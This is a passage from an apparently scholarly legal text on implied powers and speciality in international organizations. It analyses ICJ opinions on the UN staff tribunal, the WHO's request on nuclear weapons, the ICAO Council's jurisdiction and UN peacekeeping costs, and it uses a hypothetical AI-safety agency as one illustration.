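Five years later, in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice applied its test to the UN's internal affairs. The General Assembly had set up a tribunal to hear disputes between the UN and its staff. In 1953 the tribunal awarded compensation to several employees whom the Secretary-General had dismissed. He asked the Assembly for $179,420 to pay them, according to the Court's summary of the case. Some members did not want to pay, and the Assembly asked the Court whether it could lawfully refuse.

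The answer depended on whether the Assembly had the power to create a tribunal whose judgments bound the UN, because the Charter does not mention one. According to Nishitani's *The Doctrine of Implied Powers*, the United States accepted that the Charter implies powers necessary or essential to an objective, provided they are consistent with its other provisions. But it said that the Charter's objectives for the staff were appointment by the Secretary-General, regulations made by the Assembly, high standards, and recruitment from a wide range of countries. It argued that the UN could achieve all of these without a tribunal that issued final judgments.

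The Court disagreed. It thought that denying UN staff a judicial remedy would hardly be consistent with the Charter's aim of promoting freedom and justice for individuals. It held that the power to establish a tribunal was "essential to ensure the efficient working of the Secretariat" and to secure the high standards the Charter demands. The Assembly therefore could not refuse to honour the awards.

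The American argument about finality was a good one, and the Court's reply to it matters more for the doctrine than the result does. The Court conceded that the Assembly could have created a tribunal without making its judgments final, but said that only the Assembly could decide the precise nature and scope of the measures. As Nishitani explains, the test applied to the power to create a tribunal, not to each feature the Assembly chose for it.

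The test is much easier to pass when an organization describes the power it needs in general terms, but a general description may also cover details that nobody could call essential. For example, some way to resolve staff disputes is close to indispensable for an employer that national courts cannot reach, but a tribunal whose awards the Assembly must pay without review is not.

Judge Hackworth dissented again, this time arguing that there was no need to imply a power. Article 22 of the Charter lets the Assembly create whatever subsidiary organs it needs for its functions, and he considered the tribunal such an organ. Implied powers, he argued, exist to implement express powers, "not to supplant or vary" them. The majority replied that Article 22 covers organs that help the Assembly perform its own functions, and that the Assembly has no judicial functions. Gadkowski sees merit in Hackworth's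 position, because it is odd for a body to hand over judicial powers that it does not have. The majority answered that the Assembly had not handed over any powers. It was regulating the employment of staff, as Article 101 allows, and could limit the Secretary-General's powers over them by setting up the tribunal.

### Four standards

These cases leave room for at least four views of what an organization may do without express authority.

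The narrowest test is Hackworth's, which requires the power to be indispensable to the exercise of an express power. Gadkowski reports that the Soviet lawyer Grigory Tunkin went further, and thought the theory of implied powers amounted to a refusal to respect treaties and would bring chaos to international relations. States later wrote something close to Hackworth's test into the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows the International Seabed Authority only those incidental powers that are implicit in, and necessary for, the exercise of its express powers and functions.

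Peter Bekker, a Dutch lawyer, reasons from the organization's functions, as the Court did in 1949, but takes the word "essential" literally. On his reading, the organization gets only what it strictly needs to perform its functions.

The British lawyer Elihu Lauterpacht found a looser meaning of "essential" in the 1954 opinion, "something more than important, but less than indispensably requisite" (quoted in Gadkowski (2022), *Limitations to the Implied Powers of International Organizations*). Dapo Akande also reads the cases as requiring less than indispensability. This looser reading fits what the judges did in 1949 and 1954 better than the literal one, since the UN could have managed without either power. But almost any useful power can seem more than important to the people who want it, so in practice the standard comes close to requiring only that the power would help the organization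 achieve its purposes.

Finally, the Norwegian lawyer Finn Seyersted argued in the 1960s that organizations do not need implied powers because they have inherent powers. In his view, once an organization exists, it may do anything that serves its purposes unless its charter forbids it. This approach avoids having to read powers into a text that does not contain them. Manuel Rama-Montaldo objected in 1970 that it confuses capacities with powers. Some capacities, such as making treaties and bringing claims, may belong to any organization with legal personality, but the powers to carry out particular tasks depend on each charter. The 1949 opinion supports him, because the Court derived the UN's rights from the purposes and functions in its Charter rather than from its mere existence.

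Suppose that states set up an agency whose charter requires it to report each year on the safety of advanced AI models. Its only express power is to request information from governments. After two years its director wants to build a laboratory and test models that companies submit voluntarily.

| Standard | What someone has to show | May the agency build the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Indispensable to an express power | The agency cannot request information without a laboratory | No |
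| Essential, read literally | The agency cannot write a proper report from the information governments send | Only if that information is missing or unreliable |
| More than important, less than indispensable | Testing would make the report substantially better | Yes |
| Inherent powers | An objector must show that the charter forbids it or that it serves no purpose of the agency | Yes |

Under the literal standard, the answer depends on evidence and may change. The agency does not need its own laboratory if governments run good testing institutes and share their results, but it may need one if they stop sharing.

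The last two standards both allow the laboratory, but they can give different results in other cases. Suppose the director also wants to train national regulators. Training may well make AI safer, and nothing in the charter forbids it, so Seyersted would allow it. But training is harder to connect with a duty to write reports. Gadkowski's *The Basis for the Implication of Powers of International Organizations* describes a distinction drawn by the Italian lawyers Luigi Ferrari Bravo and Andrea Giardina between implied powers, which are means of performing a function the organization already has, and implied functions, which are new tasks. The laboratory is a means of reporting, while training is closer to a new task.

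### Accepted limits

Lawyers who disagree about the standard still accept some limits on implication.

An implied power may not contradict the charter. If the agency's charter said that it "shall not conduct tests", the agency could not claim an implied power to run a testing laboratory, however useful the laboratory would be. Cases are harder when the charter deals with only part of a subject. In a 1962 case about peacekeeping costs, Judge Moreno Quintana said that nobody should invoke implied powers when express powers already provide for the situation. The lawyer A. I. L. Campbell rejected implied powers that would substantially encroach on, detract from or nullify other powers. Gadkowski prefers some flexibility, because an express power may prove unworkable and leave the organization unable to perform its functions.

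The organ that uses the power must be the one entitled to it. If the Charter gives a matter to the Security Council, the General Assembly cannot act on it just because the UN as a whole may. In 1950 the Court rejected a reading of the Charter that would have helped the Assembly admit new members, because it would have almost nullified the Council's role in admissions. In the staff tribunal case, by contrast, the judges could point to provisions that made the Assembly the competent organ.

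An organization also cannot create new obligations for its members by inference alone. Gadkowski writes that nobody may presume a power that limits the exercise of state sovereignty, and that organizations have more freedom to imply powers over their internal affairs than over their relations with states. Even Seyersted did not think inherent powers let an organization bind its members. The agency's director could invite companies to submit their models, but could not order governments to require companies to submit them.

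The cases don't fit this rule neatly. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia, under the League's supervision. The League then ceased to exist, and South Africa did not place the territory under the UN's trusteeship system. In 1950 the Court held that South Africa still had to submit to supervision and that the UN could provide it. As Gadkowski explains, the judges relied on the continuing necessity for supervision. South Africa could fairly say that it had never agreed to answer to the UN, but in the Court's view the obligation was old and only the supervisor had changed. The Court had reasoned similarly in 1949, when it let the UN enforce promises that members had already made. To judge whether an implied power goes too far, a lawyer should therefore look for a commitment that the member has already accepted.

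### Can necessity be a real constraint?

Both sides in disputes over implied powers use the word "necessary". Gadkowski calls judgments of necessity inherently subjective. Judge Gros went further in 1971, saying that to invoke necessity is to step outside the law. If the word can mean anything from "indispensable" to "helpful", it does not limit the powers an organization can claim.

In *Implied Terms in Treaties* (2025), the barrister Cameron Miles proposes a stricter test for treaties in general. He argues that an interpreter must start with the express terms and find a real silence in them, then apply a heavy presumption that the silence does not imply a further term. The interpreter may fill the silence only if the treaty would otherwise fail to work or the inference is irresistible, and may add no more than is needed to fill it. Miles draws on Fitzmaurice's distinction between inferences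 that are inescapable and those that are merely possible or desirable.

His best example is a pair of opinions from 1950 on the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The treaties allowed either party to a dispute to refer it to a commission. Each side would appoint one member, and the two would agree on a third. If they could not agree within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint the third. In its first opinion the Court held that each party had a duty to appoint its own member, although the treaties did not expressly say so. Otherwise one side could make the procedure useless by doing nothing.

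The three governments still refused to appoint anyone, so the Court had to decide whether the Secretary-General could appoint the third member anyway and let a commission of two proceed. It held that he could not, because the treaties provided for a commission of three and the judges' duty was to interpret the treaties, "not to revise them". Judge Read objected in dissent that this destroyed the procedure as an effective guarantee of the treaties. He was right about the consequence, since the three governments avoided the procedure. Miles defends the Court's distinction because the implied duty filled a gap without contradicting the text, whereas the parties had not agreed to a commission of two.

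Miles, however, excludes the powers of international organizations from his theory. In his view, modern treaty interpretation only prevents a treaty from failing altogether, and he finds it hard to think of an organization's power essential enough to meet that threshold. He believes such powers come from broader assumptions about what states intended when they created the organization, and says Hackworth refused to accept the UN's separate personality for similar reasons. But Hackworth agreed that the UN could bring international claims for its own losses, and thought the need for this was self-evident. So at least one strict judge believed that an organization's power could pass a demanding test.

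Nothing obvious prevents lawyers from borrowing the discipline of this approach, even if the theory behind it does not fit charters perfectly. In the 1949 case, it would let the UN claim for its own losses and perhaps for those of agents with no other protector, but it would probably not support a general power to claim for every agent. In the 1954 case, it would support some remedy for dismissed staff, but the Assembly would have to explain why the tribunal's judgments had to be final, which the Court did not require it to do. The Assembly might have had a good explanation, for example that staff would not trust a tribunal whose awards their employer could ignore.

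A stricter test has drawbacks. Charters usually last longer than ordinary treaties and deal with a wider range of situations, so their drafters leave more unsaid. Miles accepts that what counts as necessary varies with the treaty, and that a treaty meant to develop over time may leave more room for implied terms. He also admits that the final judgment is personal to the interpreter, so a judge who favours a strong UN could follow his steps and reach a different answer from one who distrusts it.

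These steps would at least make any disagreement more specific. An organization that claims an unwritten power should have to name the duty that requires it, describe the proposed act precisely, and explain why its existing powers are not enough. The director of the AI agency would have to show which parts of the annual report the agency could not complete using governments' information, rather than rely on the general importance of safety. She could then build a laboratory large enough to complete those parts.

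## How to test whether an act falls outside an organization's field

An organization may need a power but have no right to it, because the subject belongs to its members or to some other body. The main authority on this limit is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on the WHO and nuclear weapons. The WHO had asked whether a state could lawfully use such weapons, and the Court found, by eleven votes to three, that the question lay outside the WHO's activities. It refused the request, which it had never before done to a UN organ or agency.

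### The request

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996) traces the request to a proposal that Vanuatu, Ecuador, Panama and Mexico made in the World Health Assembly. Vanuatu blamed nuclear activity in the Pacific since the 1950s for cancers, miscarriages and birth defects among its people, and said it lacked the expertise to diagnose their illnesses and the resources to treat them. Britain called the proposal "pointless and expensive". The United States objected that arms control was the responsibility of other UN organizations, and France and Russia also thought the subject unsuitable for a health assembly.

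Before the vote, the WHO's legal counsel told the Assembly that the health effects of nuclear weapons fell squarely within the WHO's mandate, and that the Assembly could also consider whether using the weapons would violate the WHO's charter. But he said the WHO had no mandate to address whether their use was lawful, and so could not refer that question to the Court. In May 1993 the Assembly approved the request anyway, in a secret ballot, by 73 votes to 40 with 10 abstentions.

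The Assembly asked whether, in view of the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach "its obligations under international law including the WHO Constitution". It said it was asking because no health service could do much for the victims of even one nuclear weapon, which made prevention the only appropriate response, and it thought prevention required clarity about whether using the weapons was legal.

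### Three conditions

The Court tested the request against the same three conditions that the ILO's request met easily in 2026.

Nobody disputed the WHO's authority to request opinions, which it had held since its 1948 agreement with the UN, but some states argued that the question was political and not legal. The judges replied that a legal question may also have political aspects, and that the motives behind the request and the political effects of an answer were irrelevant to their jurisdiction. They repeated a remark from a 1980 opinion, also given to the WHO, that an organization may particularly need legal advice when political considerations are prominent.

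The remaining condition was that the question arise within the scope of the WHO's activities. The UN Charter refers to an agency's "activities" and the WHO's charter to its "competence", but the Court attached no importance to the difference. Under either term it had to find the limits of the WHO's field, so it looked to the WHO's charter.

### The "sufficient connection" test

Article 2 of the charter lists the WHO's 22 functions. The judges noted that none of these functions mentions the legality of activities that endanger health, and that the WHO can perform all of them without knowing whether a situation is legal. If an army drops a nuclear bomb on a city, the WHO must help the survivors whether or not the attack was lawful.

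The Court accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, or of any other hazardous activity, and could take preventive measures to protect people in case someone used the weapons. But in the Court's view, the WHO had asked a different question: whether using the weapons was lawful in view of those effects.

The Assembly had relied on four of the 22 functions: coordinating international health work, proposing conventions on health matters, studying administrative and social techniques that affect public health, and taking all necessary action to attain the WHO's objective. The International Court of Justice held that none of these had "a sufficient connection" with the question. It did not define the phrase, but its reasoning suggests a practical test of whether the answer would change anything the organization has to do. The judges thought that the legality of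 nuclear weapons "in no way determines the specific measures" needed to prevent or cure their effects, such as studies, plans and procedures.

The Court also considered that a nuclear attack might make whole regions inaccessible and so prevent the WHO from delivering its services. It accepted that this was likely but held that it did not bring the legality of such an attack within the WHO's field. An organization therefore does not gain authority over an event's legality just because the event obstructs its work.

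If the WHO had instead asked whether a state may turn away international medical teams during an epidemic, the connection with its work would have been close, because the answer would have determined whether the WHO could send help without the government's permission. Under the test, an agency may ask a legal question only if the answer matters to one of its own tasks.

### The clause on "all necessary action"

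The last function on the list looks broad enough to support almost any act. It allows the WHO "to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization". That objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples, which a nuclear war would plainly set back.

The Court did not discuss this clause separately from the other functions it found to lack a sufficient connection, but the rest of its reasoning explains why the clause did not help. The clause covers only "necessary" action, and the judges had found that the WHO would have to take the same measures whatever the legal answer was. It also adds to the means the WHO may use for its objective without changing the objective. If it allowed anything that might improve health, the drafters would have had little reason to list 21 other functions. That last argument is not conclusive, since drafters often add a general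 clause in case they have forgotten something. But such a clause should cover acts of the same general kind as those on the list, and judging the conduct of war is not one of them.

The WHO replied that prevention is necessary, and that states will be readier to avoid nuclear war if they know what the law forbids. The Court pointed to a 1987 report by a WHO expert group. The group had said that preventing nuclear war was the only way to address its health effects, but that it was not the group's role to outline the political steps. It thought the WHO could contribute by distributing information on the health consequences and expanding international cooperation on health. The Court concluded that the WHO could take only those preventive actions that fell within its listed functions.

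### Speciality and the UN system

The International Court of Justice then turned to the principle of speciality and repeated its 1949 formula for implied powers. It held that a power to address the legality of nuclear weapons could not be a "necessary implication" of the WHO's charter, given the purposes its members had assigned to it.

The Court also relied on the WHO's place in the UN system. The UN Charter links the UN, which has general powers, to specialized agencies with powers over particular sectors, such as health, labour or aviation. Agreements between the UN and each agency coordinate their work. The Court said that any interpretation of the WHO's charter must therefore consider the logic of this system as well as the principle of speciality. It concluded that the WHO's responsibilities covered only public health and could not encroach on those of other parts of the system. The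 use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament belonged to the UN and lay outside the competence of every specialized agency.

In support, the Court reasoned that if an agency could examine a weapon's legality merely by showing that the weapon might affect its objectives, the notion of a specialized agency would mean almost nothing. War damages crops, schools, aircraft and copyright offices as well as hospitals, so under that test the agencies for food, education, aviation and intellectual property could all have asked the same question.

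### The WHO's earlier practice

An organization's practice can support a broad reading of its charter. The WHO had discussed nuclear weapons for years, but the Court found that its reports and resolutions dealt with the weapons' effects, not their legality. The 1993 resolution could not establish a practice by itself, because the Assembly had adopted it over opposition as soon as the question of legality came up. The WHO also applies international law and helps develop it, for example by working on a code for moving radioactive waste across borders. The Court found this unsurprising for any international organization and did not take it as evidence that the WHO had a mandate to judge the use of weapons.

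Weeramantry's evidence was better than this summary suggests. In 1969 the Assembly referred to the need for a rapid international agreement to prohibit chemical and biological weapons completely. In 1970 it described their rapid prohibition, and the destruction of existing stocks, as "a necessary measure in the fight for human health". As far as he could tell from the material before the Court, no member had objected that this was outside the WHO's mandate. He reasoned that if the legality of chemical weapons was a proper concern for the WHO, the legality of nuclear weapons was even more so.

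The Court dismissed as isolated the passages that the participants had cited. A fair reply on the narrow point is that calling on states to agree on a new prohibition is different from deciding whether existing law already prohibits something. But the resolutions are hard to reconcile with the argument about the UN system, because they concern disarmament, which the Court said lay outside the competence of specialized agencies, and the members apparently accepted them without protest.

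### Purpose and system as separate grounds

The Court gave two grounds for refusing the WHO's request. The purpose ground is that the legality of nuclear weapons has too little to do with the WHO's functions. The system ground is that weapons are the UN's responsibility. The Court introduced the system ground with "moreover" and stated its conclusion "for all these reasons", so it did not say whether either ground would have been enough alone. Both grounds give the same answer to the question the WHO asked, but they can give different answers to other questions.

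| What the WHO wants to do | Purpose ground | System ground |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the casualties of a nuclear war | Allowed, as a study of health effects | Allowed |
| Ask whether using nuclear weapons is lawful | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Ask whether a factory's pollution across a border is lawful | Probably not allowed, because the victims need the same care either way | No obvious objection |
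| Propose a treaty banning nuclear weapons | Arguably allowed, as a convention on a health matter | Not allowed |

The purpose ground seems formally sufficient, because the Court had already concluded that the charter gave the WHO no competence over legality before it discussed the UN system. The reasoning applies to any organization, even one with no connection to the UN. But taken literally, it excludes too much, as the pollution example shows. Illness never depends on whether its cause was legal, so the WHO could never ask whether any cause was legal, however ordinary the subject.

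The system ground would also have been enough to decide the case, and it better explains why nuclear weapons seemed so far outside the WHO's field. States had assigned questions of war and disarmament to other organs with their own voting rules, including the Security Council, where five states hold a veto. But the argument works only where such a system exists and has assigned the subject to another body. A lawyer would have to find an agreement that divided the work before using it against an independent organization. The two grounds together make a convincing case for the result, but a future court would have to say more about each before applying it alone.

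### The General Assembly's request

On the same day, the Court answered a very similar question from the UN General Assembly, which had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. In the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges voted thirteen to one to answer the question, with Judge Oda against. They said the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but they could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

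The UN Charter lets the General Assembly ask about any legal question, without the limit that applies to specialized agencies. The Assembly also has express functions concerning disarmament and the regulation of armaments, so it would probably have met that limit too. Many of the other objections applied to both requests. Weeramantry notes that Britain called both questions too abstract and speculative for a useful reply, and that the Court rejected such objections when it answered the General Assembly. The same judges heard argument on both requests at the same sittings in the autumn of 1995. The law of organizations rarely offers two cases this similar, and the comparison suggests that which body asked made the difference.

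Weeramantry disagreed, because he thought the WHO's question differed from the General Assembly's. The WHO had asked only about the use of nuclear weapons, not threats to use them, and only in war or other armed conflict. Its question also referred specifically to health, the environment and its own constitution. He thought the WHO had drafted the question carefully to stay within its field, and that the Court had treated it as if it were the General Assembly's.

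### Did the Court misread the question?

All three dissenters made some version of this objection. According to the United Nations' summary of the case, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, Judge Shahabuddeen read the WHO as asking about breaches of international law only where they also breached its charter. In his view, the WHO would have to deal with the results of a nuclear attack in any event, but it could still ask whether the member that caused them had broken its obligations to the organization.

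*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996) argues that the question put to the Court was about states' obligations on health and the environment, not the legality of nuclear weapons as such. It adds that the Court could have reformulated the question if the wording was unclear. In a 1982 case about a UN staff dispute, the judges called the question "infelicitously expressed and vague" and found irregularities throughout the proceedings, but they still answered what they took to be the real question.

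The text supports the majority's reading. The word "including" normally introduces an example from a larger class, so obligations "including the WHO Constitution" are wider than obligations under that charter alone. The World Health Assembly also referred, in the preamble to its resolution, to members' disagreements about "the lawfulness of the use of nuclear weapons". A court trying to establish what the Assembly meant therefore had good reason to conclude that it was asking whether the use of nuclear weapons was lawful.

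The majority is less convincing in refusing to answer even the part about the WHO's charter. It said the WHO could not ask how to interpret its charter in relation to matters outside its functions. But it seems natural for an organization to ask whether a member has broken its charter, and the legal counsel had told the Assembly that this question fell within the WHO's competence. Judge Oda, who voted with the majority, also thought the Court should have paid more attention to this part. Judge Ranjeva, also in the majority, blamed the question's structure and wanted the Court to say so more explicitly. A request confined to the charter might therefore have had a better chance of being answered.

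If the Court had accepted the question, it might still not have given the answer the sponsors wanted. Weeramantry found the breach mainly in the charter's declarations about health and in the members' general commitment to promote it. But most of the charter's specific duties concern matters such as contributions and reports, so the Court could have found no duty that a nuclear attack would break.

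### Prevention and the earlier cases

In 1998, Dapo Akande argued that the opinion departed from the Court's earlier cases on the powers of organizations, left out the WHO's role in prevention, and ignored legitimate overlap between agencies.

The earlier cases look more generous. The Court gave the UN power to bring claims for its agents in 1949 and to settle staff disputes in 1954, and both powers were broader than strictly necessary. With the same generosity in 1996, the judges might have accepted that legal advice about a grave danger to health would help the WHO do its work. Koroma argued similarly that the WHO was using an implied power when it asked the question, because it wanted legal guidance for its own functions. He pointed out that the WHO had studied the health effects of nuclear war in detail and had run a programme for victims of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident.

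The cases can still be reconciled. In 1949 and 1954 the UN was protecting and managing its own staff, which every organization must do, and no other body had a better claim to the task. The WHO asked for an opinion on how states may fight wars. The Court may have been strict about necessity in 1996 because that subject was far from the WHO's ordinary work and close to another body's. But it did not explain the difference that way, so Akande had grounds for complaint.

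His point about prevention is more damaging. The Court's central argument is that an attack has the same health effects whether it is legal or illegal. That is true after an attack, but a health organization also tries to prevent harm, and a government may be less willing to use a weapon it knows is illegal. The judges did not consider this possibility. They said only that preventive action must fall within the WHO's functions, which leaves open whether clarifying the law is such an action.

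Koroma relied on the WHO's view that no treatment could meet the needs of the victims. He cited an American estimate that a single nuclear explosion over Boston would kill 695,000 people outright and injure 735,000 more. It would destroy or badly damage 38 of the 48 acute-care hospitals and leave about 284 injured people for each available doctor. These figures are a strong argument for preventing nuclear war, but they do not establish that the WHO is the right organization to do it by legal means. That would require showing both that a legal opinion would reduce the risk and that the WHO needed to be the one to request it. The second point was especially hard to show because the General Assembly's request was already before the Court.

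### Overlap between agencies

The Court said that the WHO's responsibilities "cannot encroach" on those of other parts of the UN system. Akande objected that agencies often have a legitimate interest in the same subject. Weeramantry listed subjects that concern both the WHO and another agency: ventilation in aircraft (the aviation agency), drug patents (the intellectual property agency), herbicides (the food and agriculture agency) and unhealthy conditions in paint factories (the ILO). Weeramantry also wrote that the founders had not designed the UN family as "neatly dovetailing components", and that specialists notice aspects of a problem that others miss.

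Koroma objected that if each body had to keep strictly to its own field, the Security Council would be encroaching on health and humanitarian affairs when it dealt with humanitarian assistance. He accepted speciality as a way to avoid duplication, but thought the Court had applied it too narrowly.

Both judges are right that fields overlap, but the majority did not quite deny it. It let the WHO study nuclear weapons, a subject the UN also works on. In each of Weeramantry's examples, the WHO would deal with the health aspect of a shared subject, such as whether a herbicide causes cancer. Deciding what states may do in war is harder to describe as dealing with a health aspect. A useful way to apply the system ground is therefore to ask which aspect of the subject the organization wants to deal with, rather than whether another body also deals with it.

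Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer who had appeared for the United States in the case, pointed out that in practice the WHO could pass judgment on almost anything if damage to health were enough. Poverty, traffic, alcohol, unemployment and conventional bombing all harm health, and states have never given the WHO authority to decide which of them are lawful. The gravity of a threat affects how important it is, but does not determine which organization should deal with it, so the dissenters could not answer this point by replying that nuclear weapons are a far graver threat to health than most of these.

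### The tobacco convention

Akande used tobacco as an example, and the WHO's later work on smoking is a good test of both positions. Smoking harms health whether or not the law allows it. If the WHO could deal only with smoking's effects, it would be limited to studying and treating cancer and heart disease.

In May 2003 the WHO's World Health Assembly adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which came into force in 2005 and now has more than 180 parties. It requires governments to act on advertising, packaging, smuggling and sales to children, and it encourages them to use taxes to reduce demand. These measures affect trade, taxation and advertising, which concern other organizations or national ministries.

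The convention is consistent with the 1996 opinion. The WHO's charter expressly allows it to propose and adopt conventions on health matters, which bind only the states that choose to join. The WHO offered governments new rules and did not claim that selling cigarettes already violated international law.

But the convention weakens one part of the Court's reasoning. The judges said that the legal or illegal character of a cause of illness was "essentially immaterial" to the measures the WHO must take. Changing what is legal is one of the main measures against tobacco. A ban on advertising prevents disease by making an activity unlawful, and a health organization that wants such a ban has to know the existing rules.

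The purpose ground is therefore more convincing if it rests on the difference between proposing rules and judging conduct. The WHO has an express power to propose rules about causes of illness. It has no express power to decide whether states have broken the general law, and it seldom needs one to do its work. Even with this distinction, the WHO could not propose a treaty on nuclear weapons as it did on tobacco, because the system ground would still apply. That ground was not an obstacle for tobacco, since states had not reserved the subject for a political organ of the UN.

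### Outside matters that arise incidentally

An organization sometimes has to consider matters outside its field to do a job within it. The Court considered this situation in a 2020 judgment on the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had cut relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar complained to the ICAO Council, which has an express power to decide disagreements about the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation.

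The four governments objected that aviation was a minor part of the dispute. They said they had closed their airspace in response to Qatar's support for terrorism and interference in their affairs. International law allows a state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that respond to another state's earlier wrongful act. To rule on this defence, the Council would have to judge Qatar's conduct in matters unrelated to aviation, which the governments argued an aviation body had no authority to do.

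The Council rejected the objection, and the Court unanimously dismissed the governments' appeal. The Court found a real disagreement about the Chicago Convention, and it did not matter that this had arisen in a wider political dispute. The prospect of a defence based on countermeasures did not take away the Council's jurisdiction either. The Court held that the Council could examine issues outside civil aviation if it did so only to decide a dispute within its jurisdiction. Otherwise, a government accused of breaking the convention could stop the case by choosing a defence from another area of law. The Court had reasoned similarly in 1972, in an appeal between India and Pakistan.

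The ICAO Council had to decide a case that the Chicago Convention expressly assigned to it, and it might not have been able to do so without examining the outside issue. The WHO, by contrast, asked about the legality of nuclear weapons as a subject in its own right, and no vote, programme or complaint depended on the answer. The bakery case of 1926 supports the same distinction, since the ILO could regulate the work of bakery owners only incidentally, in order to protect employees.

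It seems to follow that a technical body may consider an outside matter only if three conditions are met. Its charter must assign it a task, it must need to resolve the outside matter to complete that task, and it must use its conclusion only for that task. If the ICAO Council had found that Qatar supported terrorism, it could have used the finding to decide whether the airspace closures were lawful, but not to recommend sanctions.

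The judgment helps some technical bodies more than others. The ICAO Council was settling a dispute between states under an express power, and the defendants raised the outside issue. A body that only collects statistics or issues advice has no dispute to settle, so it would find it harder to show that it must resolve a question from another field. The judgment concerned who may decide such matters, and left open whether a council of aviation representatives would decide them well.

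### Do the two doctrines conflict?

In 1996 the Court discussed implied powers and speciality in the same paragraph and saw no conflict between them. In its view, an implied power is an unwritten means of pursuing the purposes that states gave the organization. A power unrelated to those purposes cannot be a necessary implication of the charter, so anyone who applies the test for implied powers properly will also respect speciality. Gadkowski likewise argues that implied powers supplement attributed powers rather than contradict them, because a lawyer can always trace an implied power back to the charter.

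This is logically right, but it does not settle many cases, and the dissents show why. Koroma accepted both doctrines in nearly the same terms as the majority, but he described the WHO's purpose differently and so reached the opposite result, that it had a legitimate implied power to ask its question. The majority took the WHO's task to be protecting people from the effects of dangerous activities, whatever the legal status of those activities. Koroma thought the task included preventing catastrophes, by legal means if necessary.

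Charters usually leave room for both descriptions. Gadkowski notes that states often word an organization's purposes ambiguously, which makes it easy for an interpreter to exceed them and to treat the ends as justifying the means. Klabbers, in *Inter-disciplinarity and the Law of International Organizations*, finds a deeper problem with relying on purposes, because the theory that organizations exist to perform functions can help explain why they have powers but not why some have broader powers than others. He gives the example of membership. The League of Nations refused to admit Liechtenstein because it had no army and could not help keep the peace. The UN has the same basic function but admitted Liechtenstein in 1990, when it still had no army, so something other than function must explain the different outcomes.

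Engström (2012), in *Constructing the powers of international institutions*, regards claims about powers as inherently ambiguous and treats disputes over them as a debate between two familiar sides. One side sees implied powers as a way to make institutions effective, while the other sees the same powers as "competence creep". Attribution can be used to argue for limiting powers.

Each doctrine can support either side of a dispute. A government that dislikes a new programme may cite speciality against the organization, but the WHO's staff could also cite it, for instance to stop a political organ of the UN from rewriting technical standards for vaccines. A secretariat often relies on implied powers to expand its work, but members who want a reluctant secretariat to act can use the same doctrine to argue that it has the authority. The majority and the dissenters in 1996 would have had less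 to disagree about if the WHO's charter had stated whether "preventive" work included seeking rulings on the conduct of states.

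## Who decides whether an organization has exceeded its powers

A limit on an organization's powers has little effect unless someone can apply it. In most countries a court can strike down a ministry's unauthorized acts, but few international organizations are subject to such a court. The organ that wants to act first decides for itself whether it has the power to. A member that disagrees can sometimes bring the question before judges. Otherwise it can withhold money, ignore the decision or leave the organization.

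### The peacekeeping costs case

In November 1956, after Britain, France and Israel had attacked Egypt, the UN General Assembly set up an emergency force to supervise the ceasefire. In July 1960 the Security Council authorized military assistance to the newly independent Congo, and the Secretary-General assembled a second force. The Assembly divided the costs among the members, starting with $10 million for the Middle East force. For the Congo force, it apportioned $48.5 million in 1960 and appropriated another $100 million for January to October 1961. Several members, led by the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay for one or both forces.

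In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these sums were "expenses of the Organization", which the UN Charter requires members to bear in shares set by the Assembly. France had proposed asking first whether the Assembly's spending decisions conformed to the Charter, but the Assembly rejected the amendment. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the Court considered conformity anyway, because it did not believe the Assembly had meant to restrict what the Court could examine. Judge Spiropoulos agreed with the result but thought the vote showed that the Assembly had meant to impose such a restriction, and he declined to say whether the peacekeeping resolutions complied with the Charter.

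The main objection was that the wrong organ had acted. The Charter requires the Assembly to refer to the Security Council any question of peace and security on which "action" is necessary, and the objectors concluded that only the Council could arrange and finance a military force. The Court replied that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", not exclusive, and that "action" here means coercion against a state. The force in Egypt had entered with the government's consent, and the force in the Congo had no authority to take military action against any state, so neither was coercive in this sense. The objectors also complained that the Secretary-General, not the Council, had chosen which countries sent troops to the Congo, but the Court found that the Council had repeatedly endorsed what he did.

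The Charter's wording and the Assembly's practice both weighed against another argument, that members must pay only for ordinary administration. The Charter uses "administrative budgets" in the paragraph on specialized agencies but only "budget" in the one on the UN. The Assembly had also included operational programmes in its regular budget for years.

The Court held, by nine votes to five, that the costs were expenses of the UN. It accepted that money spent on something outside the UN's purposes could not be such an expense. But it said that when the UN takes action that can reasonably be called appropriate to one of its stated purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires the Organization". The Court explained that states often have a procedure for testing whether an official act is valid, but the UN has none. In 1945, governments had rejected proposals to give the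 Court ultimate authority to interpret the Charter. The Court therefore concluded that "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction".

The words "in the first place at least" allow someone else to reach a different answer later. But the organ's own answer stands unless someone with the right to take the question further does so.

The Court added that if the wrong organ had acted, the irregularity would be internal to the UN, and the UN might still owe the money. Companies are sometimes in the same position when an agent signs a contract without authority. The rule is fair to suppliers and to governments that sent troops in good faith, but it meant the objectors could be right about the division of powers and still have to pay.

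President Winiarski dissented because he thought that an organ's act is not lawful merely because it pursues one of the UN's purposes. The Charter describes those purposes very widely and also prescribes the means of pursuing them. This is a serious criticism of the presumption, since peace is the UN's first purpose and a competent lawyer can connect almost any UN programme to it. The majority's best defence is that it did not rely on the presumption alone. It said the presumption might have been enough, but it also examined the legal basis of both forces in detail.

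### What happened to the unpaid bills

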